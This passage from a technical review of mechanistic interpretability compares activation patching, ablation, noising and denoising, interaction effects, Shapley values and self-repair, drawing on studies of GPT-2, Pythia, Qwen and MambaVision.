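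The objections to the language model experiments are stronger. The patch in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, and Wu and colleagues considered this a failure to find any relevant structure. They noted that the logit difference can fall by about 50% without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of this size is still large for one component, since several components usually share a signal. They had also reported the effect for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction may simply force one answer and would probably not work for other facts.

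### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In November 2025 Grant and colleagues asked how often common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution, and when this matters. They tested three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The third is Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They compared the altered states with natural ones by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one must move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered states were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They did not conclude that the methods were invalid, because divergence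 does not necessarily affect the result.

Divergence from natural activations is harmless to many claims if it lies in directions that don't affect the rest of the computation. If W is the next weight matrix and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing downstream. Divergence can also be harmless in directions that do matter. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a value, and a patch changes it from 4 to 2 while a related value stays high. This combination may never occur naturally, but the output is the same.

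Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in that context but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The network chooses class A if the sum of the units' outputs is positive. Natural class A states activate the first or second unit, and natural class B states activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes makes the network classify both class B states as A, which seems to confirm that this difference represents the class. In one of the two cases, however, the whole effect comes from the third unit, which no natural input activates. When they moved the altered state to the nearest mixture of class A states, the third unit became inactive and the intervention no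 longer changed the decision.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context value and a third class, C. The same patch gives class A when the context value is below 0.75 but class C when it is just above 0.75, even though no natural input would give class C at those context values. Testing an intervention in only one context could therefore miss the problem.

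Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect a layer's output can still mislead a researcher studying individual steps inside the layer.

Grant and colleagues propose reducing divergence by adding a penalty while DAS searches for a direction. For each patch, they average natural states that have the properties the patched state should have, and penalise distance from that average. In the Boundless DAS experiment, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, replacing the usual training objective with a version of this penalty cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with both.

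Grant and colleagues also trained directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. The penalty improved accuracy on the new classes, and across 30 training runs divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. This is good evidence that natural-looking patches generalise better in a simple setting. But the penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and they acknowledge that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. They had no general method for telling harmless divergence from harmful divergence.

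### Planted pathways in four language models

Testing such a method requires knowing which interventions work through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject in one task, and between "he" and "she" in the other. Each planted unit responds only if activity along some direction exceeds the highest level it reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways are inactive on those prompts and do not change the models' decisions there.

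Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, average differences and several forms of DAS. They repeated each with the pathways switched off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism.

In three of the four families of pathways, at least one unit goes outside its natural range. Pathways in the first family consist of new units that are normally silent, those in the second drive one existing neuron, and those in the third drive 64. Pathways in the fourth family drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

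Liu and Chen then checked how well various tests separated successes by the wrong mechanism from genuine ones. The score is the probability that a wrong-mechanism success ranks above a genuine one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The ranges below cover both tasks and all four models.

| Test | Some unit leaves its range | Every unit stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
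| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much natural activity varies in each direction. Grant and colleagues suggested a test that isolates the unnatural part of a patched state, adds it to natural states and checks whether the output changes.

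The distance measures at the intervention site performed poorly. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural state scored 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural activity than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change. This casts doubt on automatic warnings such as those in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score language models' answers. The library flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance is large, and labels it pernicious if the patch also has a substantial effect, but that effect may still come from the natural mechanism.

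Liu and Chen's own test examines what happens after the intervention. For each answer, they record the range of every later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to that answer. They then rerun the intervention while forcing those neurons to stay within their ranges. If D is the logit difference after the intervention and D_c is the difference with clamping, the score is

max(0, sign(D)(D − D_c)) / median natural |D|.

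A score of 1 means the decision lost as much support as a typical natural decision has. Changes that have no effect on later layers score 0.

Clamping worked well whenever a single unit left its range. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check, because clamping the new silent units is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. The other family is a harder test, and clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on it in the three larger models. Moving the later activity towards nearby natural patterns before clamping raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the pronoun task, the improved test scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, so no test detects this kind of pathway reliably.

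DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task with one of the first three families present, 81–100% of its successes came mainly from the pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural later activity during training cut this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the real signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still used the pathways.

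These experiments show what happens if a usable hidden pathway exists, but not how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions scored above 1, and full patches never did. They also ran DAS in Pythia-6.9B while excluding the direction of greatest variation and the one DAS had found before. DAS still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, but none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This suggests that the real signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues' argument would predict.

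Qwen was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of its 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may have compensated for the clamping.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only some kinds of pathway. On models with planted pathways, a score above 1 flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when a unit left its range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it does not cover pathways through attention or at other positions.

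### From producing an answer to removing one

Most of these experiments patch activity to produce a particular answer, whereas an ablation usually tests whether an answer disappears. Grant and colleagues' proof applies to both, because mixing parts of natural states has the same consequences whatever the purpose. But the risk of a false conclusion is higher with ablation. A hidden pathway must push the output in the right direction to produce one specific wrong answer, while almost any disturbance is enough to spoil an answer. A fall in performance is therefore weaker evidence about what the component contributed.

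Hidden pathways can also make a component look less important than it is, for instance if the constant fitted in optimal ablation activates such a pathway. Liu and Chen's test could check for this, because it compares the altered run with natural runs that give the same answer. The test is harder to apply when an ablation leaves the model with no clear answer.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) directly tests whether ablation does damage by removing content or merely by disturbing the network. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process an image as a sequence. Setting a block's output x to its mean is the same as adding Δ = mean − x. For comparison, Kousar and Zia left x in place and added Δ with its values shuffled among the channels. This disturbance has the same size and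 enters at the same point, but is unrelated to what the block computed.

On 50,000 images, ablating a block of the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled disturbance did almost the same damage, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In two models that use only attention, ablation lowered accuracy more than the disturbance did, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T, so the comparison can detect lost content. Part of the difference between the models arises because ablation did little damage in MambaVision. Relative to the total damage, the content-specific part was about as large in the smallest MambaVision model as in Swin-T.

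Shuffling can create an unnatural state by moving large values into channels whose values are normally small. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore also flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels, which preserves each channel's magnitude, and obtained nearly the same average result in MambaVision.

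Giving a block a natural value by resampling does not guarantee less damage than setting it to its mean. In the smallest model, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation for seven of the twelve blocks and significantly less for none. As in the test networks, the random draw adds its own variation, which here makes the change about √2 times as large as under mean ablation.

### When an unnatural state is still informative

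Researchers can't simply avoid unnatural states. In the network y = b + 3|a − b|, a and b are equal on every natural input, so the formulas y = a and y = b fit natural runs equally well. To find out whether the output comes from a or from b, researchers have to give them different values, which never happens naturally.

That combination is a problem only if the rest of the network doesn't process it in the usual way. In the sole-route example, y = a, suppose a is always 0 or 1. Setting it to 0.5 is unnatural, but the output still follows the same rule, so the result correctly describes what a does. Similarly, a network of ReLU units applies one fixed linear rule as long as the same units stay active. Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether an intervention changes which units are active, as one did in their class A example.

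Smaller interventions sometimes help. If the extra term were 3·max(0, |a − b| − 0.5), changing a by less than 0.5 would keep the term at zero and correctly show that y depends on b alone. Smaller interventions don't help in the original network, because any mismatch between a and b adds to the output.

The purpose of the experiment also matters. An engineer who plans to delete a component permanently needs to know how the network behaves without it. In y = b + 3|a − b|, setting a to zero correctly predicts that the output will be wrong whenever b is 1. A claim about how the intact network computes its answer requires a further check. If we resample a while holding |a − b| at its natural value of 0, the output doesn't change, so a was not supplying the answer.

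## Redundant components and interactions between components

An ablation can leave a network in a natural state and still mislead, because the effect of removing a component depends on which other components remain. In the redundant pair, y = min(1, a + b), removing a doesn't change the output if b is intact, but lowers it by 1 if b is already gone. Both results are correct, but ablating one component at a time gives only the first.

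### Patterns over sets of components

Let D(S) be the fall in output when a researcher removes every component in the set S at once. For two components, the interaction effect is the part of the joint fall that the separate falls don't account for:

I(a, b) = D(a, b) − D(a) − D(b).

It equals the amount by which the effect of removing a grows once b is removed. The table gives these quantities for four of the test networks. For the counterweight network, the pair is a and the later component r that opposes it.

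| Network | D(first) | D(second) | D(both) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Joint requirement | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cancelling pair | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterweight | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

Ablating one component at a time gives each component of the redundant pair a score of 0. When the output requires both components, each gets a score of 1. These scores add up to 2, although the whole output is only 1, because the method counts the same output twice.

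In the cancelling pair, the single effects are accurate and add up correctly. But a is needed only to offset b, so a's score doesn't show that the network can't produce its output without a.

A positive interaction doesn't prove redundancy, because the counterweight network also has one. Once a is removed, r has nothing left to offset. The single effects help distinguish the two cases, since removing r alone raises the output, while removing a redundant component alone doesn't change it.

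Ablating pairs of components may not be enough to reveal redundancy either. In y = min(1, a + b + c), removing any one or two components doesn't change y, but removing all three does.

The redundant pair is the same function as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) used this form to build an OR gate into a one-layer transformer with two heads, and none of the three circuit-finding methods tested on it identified both inputs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that such misses are systematic, because any method that tests what changes when a cause is absent will miss causes that are each sufficient alone, a situation philosophers call overdetermination.

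### Noising and denoising

Researchers can also start from a corrupted run and try to restore the behaviour. They take a clean input, such as an IOI sentence, and a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. In noising, they put a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run and measure how much of the behaviour is lost. In denoising, they put the clean activation into the corrupted run and measure how much returns. Resample ablation is a form of noising.

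In the test networks, let a and b be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Network | Noising a | Denoising a |
|---|---|---|
| Sole route | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant pair | 0 | 1 |
| Joint requirement | 1 | 0 |
| Cancelling pair | 1 | 1 |
| Counterweight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats the usual interpretation that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency. In the table, whether a is necessary or sufficient depends on the state of b. It is necessary in the redundant pair if b is corrupted, and sufficient in the joint requirement if b is clean.

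Heimersheim and Nanda give an example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head leaves "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean value reflects the clean values of everything before it. Full recovery therefore doesn't show that the restored component produced the answer alone.

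In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify connections by comparing a circuit found by noising with one found by denoising. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. An ADDER connection contributes independently of the others.

They tested the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR connections, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER connections, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same role in the IOI circuit, while the inputs to an AND gate typically had different roles. One would expect this if OR gates join a component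 to its backups.

The work also explains why repeated searches often return different circuits. A greedy search tests connections in sequence and discards any whose removal changes little. Given two redundant inputs, it discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which has then become indispensable. Chen and colleagues found that circuits from the combined method varied less between runs, and that deleting them from the model did more damage than deleting circuits of the same size found by noising. The combined method's circuits were no more faithful, however, because one input per OR gate is enough to reproduce the behaviour.

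The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, ordinary additive connections end up in the AND group. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the two circuits about the same number of connections. Each connection still gets a discrete label, although interactions in a trained network come in degrees.

### The interaction inside a noising effect

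Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived exactly how noising and denoising differ. Let x be the clean input, x′ the corrupted input and M a component. Y(x, M(x′)) is the network's output on x when M's output is replaced with its output from x′. The network's input and the input used for M's output can each be x or x′, so there are four possible runs.

| | M clean | M corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the input clean | Y(x) | Y(x, M(x′)) |
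| Rest of the input corrupted | Y(x′, M(x)) | Y(x′) |

The noising effect is the difference between the two runs in the top row. The denoising effect is the difference between the two in the bottom row, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the pure indirect effect, or PIE. It is "indirect" because it runs from the input to the output by way of M, and "pure" because everything that bypasses M keeps its corrupted value. Subtracting the bottom row from the top gives

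noising effect = PIE + INT,

INT = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′).

Later layers recompute in all four runs, so both measures include those layers' responses. INT is −1 for either component of the redundant pair and +1 for either component of the joint requirement. I(a, b) has the opposite signs because it measures how M's effect changes when another component is removed, while INT measures how that effect changes when the rest is restored.

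The size of INT depends on how curved the later computation is. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the corrupted and clean inputs, and δ_B the change in what bypasses it, namely the incoming residual stream and, for an attention head, the other heads in its layer. If z′ is the stream in the corrupted run, the four runs place it at z′, z′ + δ_M, z′ + δ_B and z′ + δ_M + δ_B, the corners of a parallelogram. Let Ψ(z) be the final output as a function of the stream. The noising and denoising effects are the changes in Ψ along two opposite sides, so their difference is an integral of second derivatives over the area between them:

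INT = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ δ_Mᵀ ∇²Ψ(z′ + sδ_M + tδ_B) δ_B ds dt,

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives, and the maximum is over the parallelogram. INT is zero if M or its bypass doesn't change between the inputs, or if their effects on the output add. In the joint requirement, y = ab, both changes have length 1 and the mixed second derivative is 1, so INT = 1, the largest value the bound allows. The redundant pair has a kink at a + b = 1, where second derivatives don't exist, but the four-run formula still applies.

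The bound predicts that noising and denoising will agree when the clean and corrupted inputs are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each measure and compared the rankings.

| Task | Model | Corrupted input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
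| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | A different year | 0.513 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | A different year | 0.10 |

Using similar inputs makes the two measures agree, but it can hide heads that matter. Under noising with swapped names, none of the four induction heads rank among the top 26, whereas induction head 5.5 ranks second when the names are unrelated. Models compiled from known code avoid most of the problem because their INT is usually negligible. It was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. Good results for a circuit-finding method on such models are therefore weak evidence that it can handle interactions in trained ones.

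In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of IOI sentences, using unrelated names for the corrupted versions.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
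| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but the interaction cancels most of it, so the head ranks twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 ranks second by pure effect but 142nd by noising. Corrupting it raises the logit difference, so a researcher who relied on noising could mistake this name mover for a harmful head.

Ranking heads by pure effect causes different errors. Noising ranks all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in the top 26, but pure effect ranks only one of them that high, head 5.5, at 19th. These heads help the model detect a repeated name. The corrupted sentences don't contain one, so restoring a single head does little while the rest of the chain is still processing unrelated names.

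### Interactions among many heads

Most circuit studies score heads individually and then ablate them in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show what the individual scores leave out. Let Y(R) be the output when a researcher noises every component in the set R. For any set C,

D(C) = Σ D(M) + Σ I(T),

where the first sum is over single components M in C and the second over all subsets T of C with at least two members. Each interaction is

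I(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Y(R),

summed over all subsets R of T, including the empty set and T itself. For a pair, this is the same I(a, b) as before. The expansion holds because each Y(R) appears in many terms with alternating signs, and everything cancels except the intact output and the output with all of C ablated. A circuit of 26 heads has 325 pairwise interactions and more than 67 million interactions in total.

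These terms can be large enough that ablating more heads does less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads evidently help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowered the difference by 1.44. With the circuit already ablated, removing them raised the difference by 1.08, so their net effect had shifted towards the wrong name. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit in 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

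The study that described the greater-than circuit did not ablate its early MLP layers in combination. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing MLP 1 lowered performance by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate drops (0.891). The two layers partly duplicate each other, so scores for single layers understate their joint importance.

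The meaning of an interaction's sign depends on the signs of the single effects. In the IOI circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous token, duplicate token or induction head have negative interactions, as in the joint requirement. This makes sense because the S-inhibition heads use information from the other heads. The negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads in a similar way, but all eight of those pairs have positive interactions, because ablating an S-inhibition head reduces a harm instead of a benefit. For instance, without S-inhibition head 8.6, the effect of ablating negative name mover 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62.

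Whether components interact also depends on how the researcher divides the network. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) compiled a small transformer that detects the letter A followed by B. The same computation can be divided into components in two ways. If one component represents the completed pattern, a purely additive model predicts the detector perfectly. If the components represent only the previous letter and the current letter, an additive model explains about half of the variation, and explaining the rest requires a product of the two.

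### How group ablations revealed the backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while testing their suspicion that the model contained several copies of each kind of head. They ablated all three name movers together. When that did little damage, they repeated their path patching on the altered model to see which heads now affected the logits directly. The main ones were now heads that had previously made small positive contributions, and negative name mover 10.7 had switched to supporting the correct name.

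Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of these heads resemble name movers. Of the other four, heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers its logit.

The discovery led them to a stricter test of circuits. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but it is not a complete account of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit C complete if it keeps matching the full model M when the same heads K are removed from both. For every subset K of C,

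|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average logit difference. With two identical routes, removing the known one leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still succeeds. The IOI circuit passed this test for random subsets and for whole groups of heads. A search that built up K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Important interactions thus remained outside the account, and the sets that exposed them mixed heads from several groups.

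They judged individual heads in a similar way. A head belongs in the circuit if removing it matters once some other set of heads has been removed, even if removing it from the intact circuit doesn't matter. Every head met this standard, although removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

The four backups that resemble name movers all have a negative INT, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers. If so, each should matter more once the name movers are ablated. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, the effect of head 10.6 grew by 0.10, but the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by less than 0.02.

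INT compares runs in which the whole input differs, so it does not isolate the influence of the name movers. Head 10.10 has an effect of 0.481 when everything else is corrupted and 0.113 when everything else is clean. With only the name movers corrupted, its effect is still about 0.10, so the name movers alone can't explain why it matters less on clean sentences. The way Wang and colleagues chose the backups may also contribute to the discrepancy. They selected heads by the size of their direct effect after the knockout rather than by how much that effect had grown, and they froze the other heads while measuring it.

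The biggest changes were in heads that look less like name movers. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of head 11.2 rose from −0.36 to 0.24, so a head that hurt performance in the intact model began to help.

The three unresponsive heads may still be redundant with one another. In y = min(1, a + b + c), removing a does not increase the effect of removing b, because c still keeps y at 1. Group ablation can test for this. Erramilli found that setting the name movers to their averages lowered the logit difference by 0.463, doing the same to all eight backups lowered it by 0.350, and doing both lowered it by 1.869, an interaction of 1.055. The eight separate interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured add up to about 1.06. If the backups mostly compensated for one another, the group interaction should be clearly larger than that sum. But the two papers used different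 replacement values and sentences, so the close match may be partly luck.

The strongest interaction Erramilli found was between the name movers and the negative name movers. Averaged over eight forms of the sentence, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and removing the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. Removing both raised it by 0.136, far less than the 1.966 expected from adding the two effects. This resembles the counterweight network, because the negative heads have much less to suppress without the name movers.

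Erramilli then tried to predict the effect of ablating new combinations of these heads. An additive model, which summed the groups' separate effects, explained 75% of the variation. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 89%, but including the interaction between name movers and backups raised it only to 77%. An interaction that is obvious when whole groups are ablated can still matter little for smaller ablations. In another experiment, on eight directions related to refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, an additive model explained 98% of the variation, and adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve it.

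### Averaging over subsets

Since a component's effect depends on what else is present, one response is to average over all the possibilities. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this. Let v(S) be the output when only the components in S are intact. For n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

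summed over every set S that excludes i. It is the average change from restoring i when a researcher restores all the components one by one in random order.

Two components can be restored in only two orders. Restoring component a first gives its denoising effect, and restoring it last gives its noising effect, so its Shapley value φ(a) is the average of the two, or PIE + ½INT. Components a and b therefore each get 0.5 in both the redundant pair and the joint requirement, while in the cancelling pair they get 1 and −1. Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact output and the output with everything removed, so the redundant pair's effect is not missed and the joint requirement's effect is not counted twice.

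The number of subsets to test doubles with each added component. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, which requires only eight subsets. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. To reduce the computation, researchers can sample random orders of the components or leave out interactions among larger groups. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) used a pairwise approximation for the 704 heads of TinyLlama on school mathematics problems and found that the most important heads were mostly in layers 8 to 16. A pairwise approximation can fail when more than two components are redundant with each other. In y = min(1, a + b + c), each component has a Shapley value of ⅓, but keeping only the single and pairwise terms gives each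 of them 0.

If only a few interactions matter, they can be found without testing every pair. Erramilli built an artificial system of 64 components with two single effects and two interacting pairs, then changed many components at once and fitted a model with a term for every component and every pair. Between 64 and 72 measurements were enough to recover the pairs, whereas testing each pair separately would take 2,016. Real networks may have many more interactions than this system. For the narrower task of finding the IOI backups, the combined ablations in *Conditional Co-Ablation* also worked much better than single ones.

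Shapley values also rely on unnatural states. The formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so about half of the average comes from runs in which more than half of the other components are missing. Some Shapley values for heads do not describe ablations. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) calculates them for a separate classifier that uses measurements from the heads. A high value there means that a head's measurements are useful to the classifier, but it doesn't show what would happen if the head were removed.

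Even with exact values and natural states, the average discards information that matters for ablation. Component a can score 0.5 both in the redundant pair, where removing it does nothing, and in the joint requirement, where removing it destroys the output. Reporting the noising and denoising effects separately distinguishes the two networks and requires the same four runs. In the redundant pair, the noising effect is 0 and the denoising effect is 1, while in the joint requirement these values are reversed.

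## Compensation by later layers after a removal

In the redundant pair, removing a does no damage because b was already contributing. Damage can also stay small because a component in a later layer changes its output in response to the removal of an earlier one, restoring part of the behaviour. This is compensation, which most papers call self-repair.

### Measuring compensation

Compensation is the gap between the total effect of an ablation and its direct effect:

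compensation = total effect − direct effect.

The direct and total effects are changes in the output, so they are negative when the ablation lowers it. In the counterweight network, where r cancels half of what a contributes, removing a has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of −0.5, so the compensation is −0.5 − (−1) = 0.5. In the redundant pair, both effects are 0, so there is no compensation.

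Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, apply this definition to attention heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network must have made up the other 0.3. This amount is negative when removing a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect. Later components are then working worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage rather than repair.

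A component can be redundant and also compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that on the IOI task, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small directly add 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the three name movers are removed. The 0.57 is redundancy and the additional 1.11 is compensation. Removing the name movers lowered the total logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model after the removal lowered it by another 0.57, which confirms that their response matters. This drop was smaller than 1.11, presumably because components after the backups responded in turn.

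### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues measured compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. They ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from 15 other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that use it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute far more than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect.

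Late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the top answer, which partly cancels the attention layers' contribution. After an ablation, they lowered it by less.

McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle of the network, where the responses were strongest, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. An attention layer's direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. Almost all of the response there came from MLP layers erasing less. Little came from an increase in another attention layer's direct effect, which is the response that gave the effect its name.

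### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one opposing component, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, works. This head is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

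The head's weights show the same pattern across the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the head attends to the token more than to any other when the model predicts it. For 84.70%, the token is among the ten that the head suppresses most when attending to it. When McDougall and colleagues ablated everything in the head except this mechanism, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text.

Copy suppression heads compensate for an ablation because they have less to suppress once a researcher removes the components that made the prediction. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name mover heads on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation.

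The name movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to the correct name and the backup heads attend less to it. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads therefore suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. It is not clear what the backup heads detect. Removing the direction that encodes the correct name from the name movers' output hardly changed what most of the backup heads did.

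### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on general text in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, again by resampling. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Later layers compensated for many heads, but rarely by a fixed proportion. For the same head, compensation could be close to zero on one token and exceed the whole direct effect on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction.

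Compensation occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. In Pythia models the attention and MLP parts of a layer run side by side, so no head or neuron comes after these heads. Only the final normalisation does. It divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation changes this factor to S′, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

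where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so S′ is smaller than S and everything that remains counts for more. With a logit of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has offset 0.19 of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. The choice of replacement also matters. For one head of Pythia-160M, the residual stream became shorter on 91% of the selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

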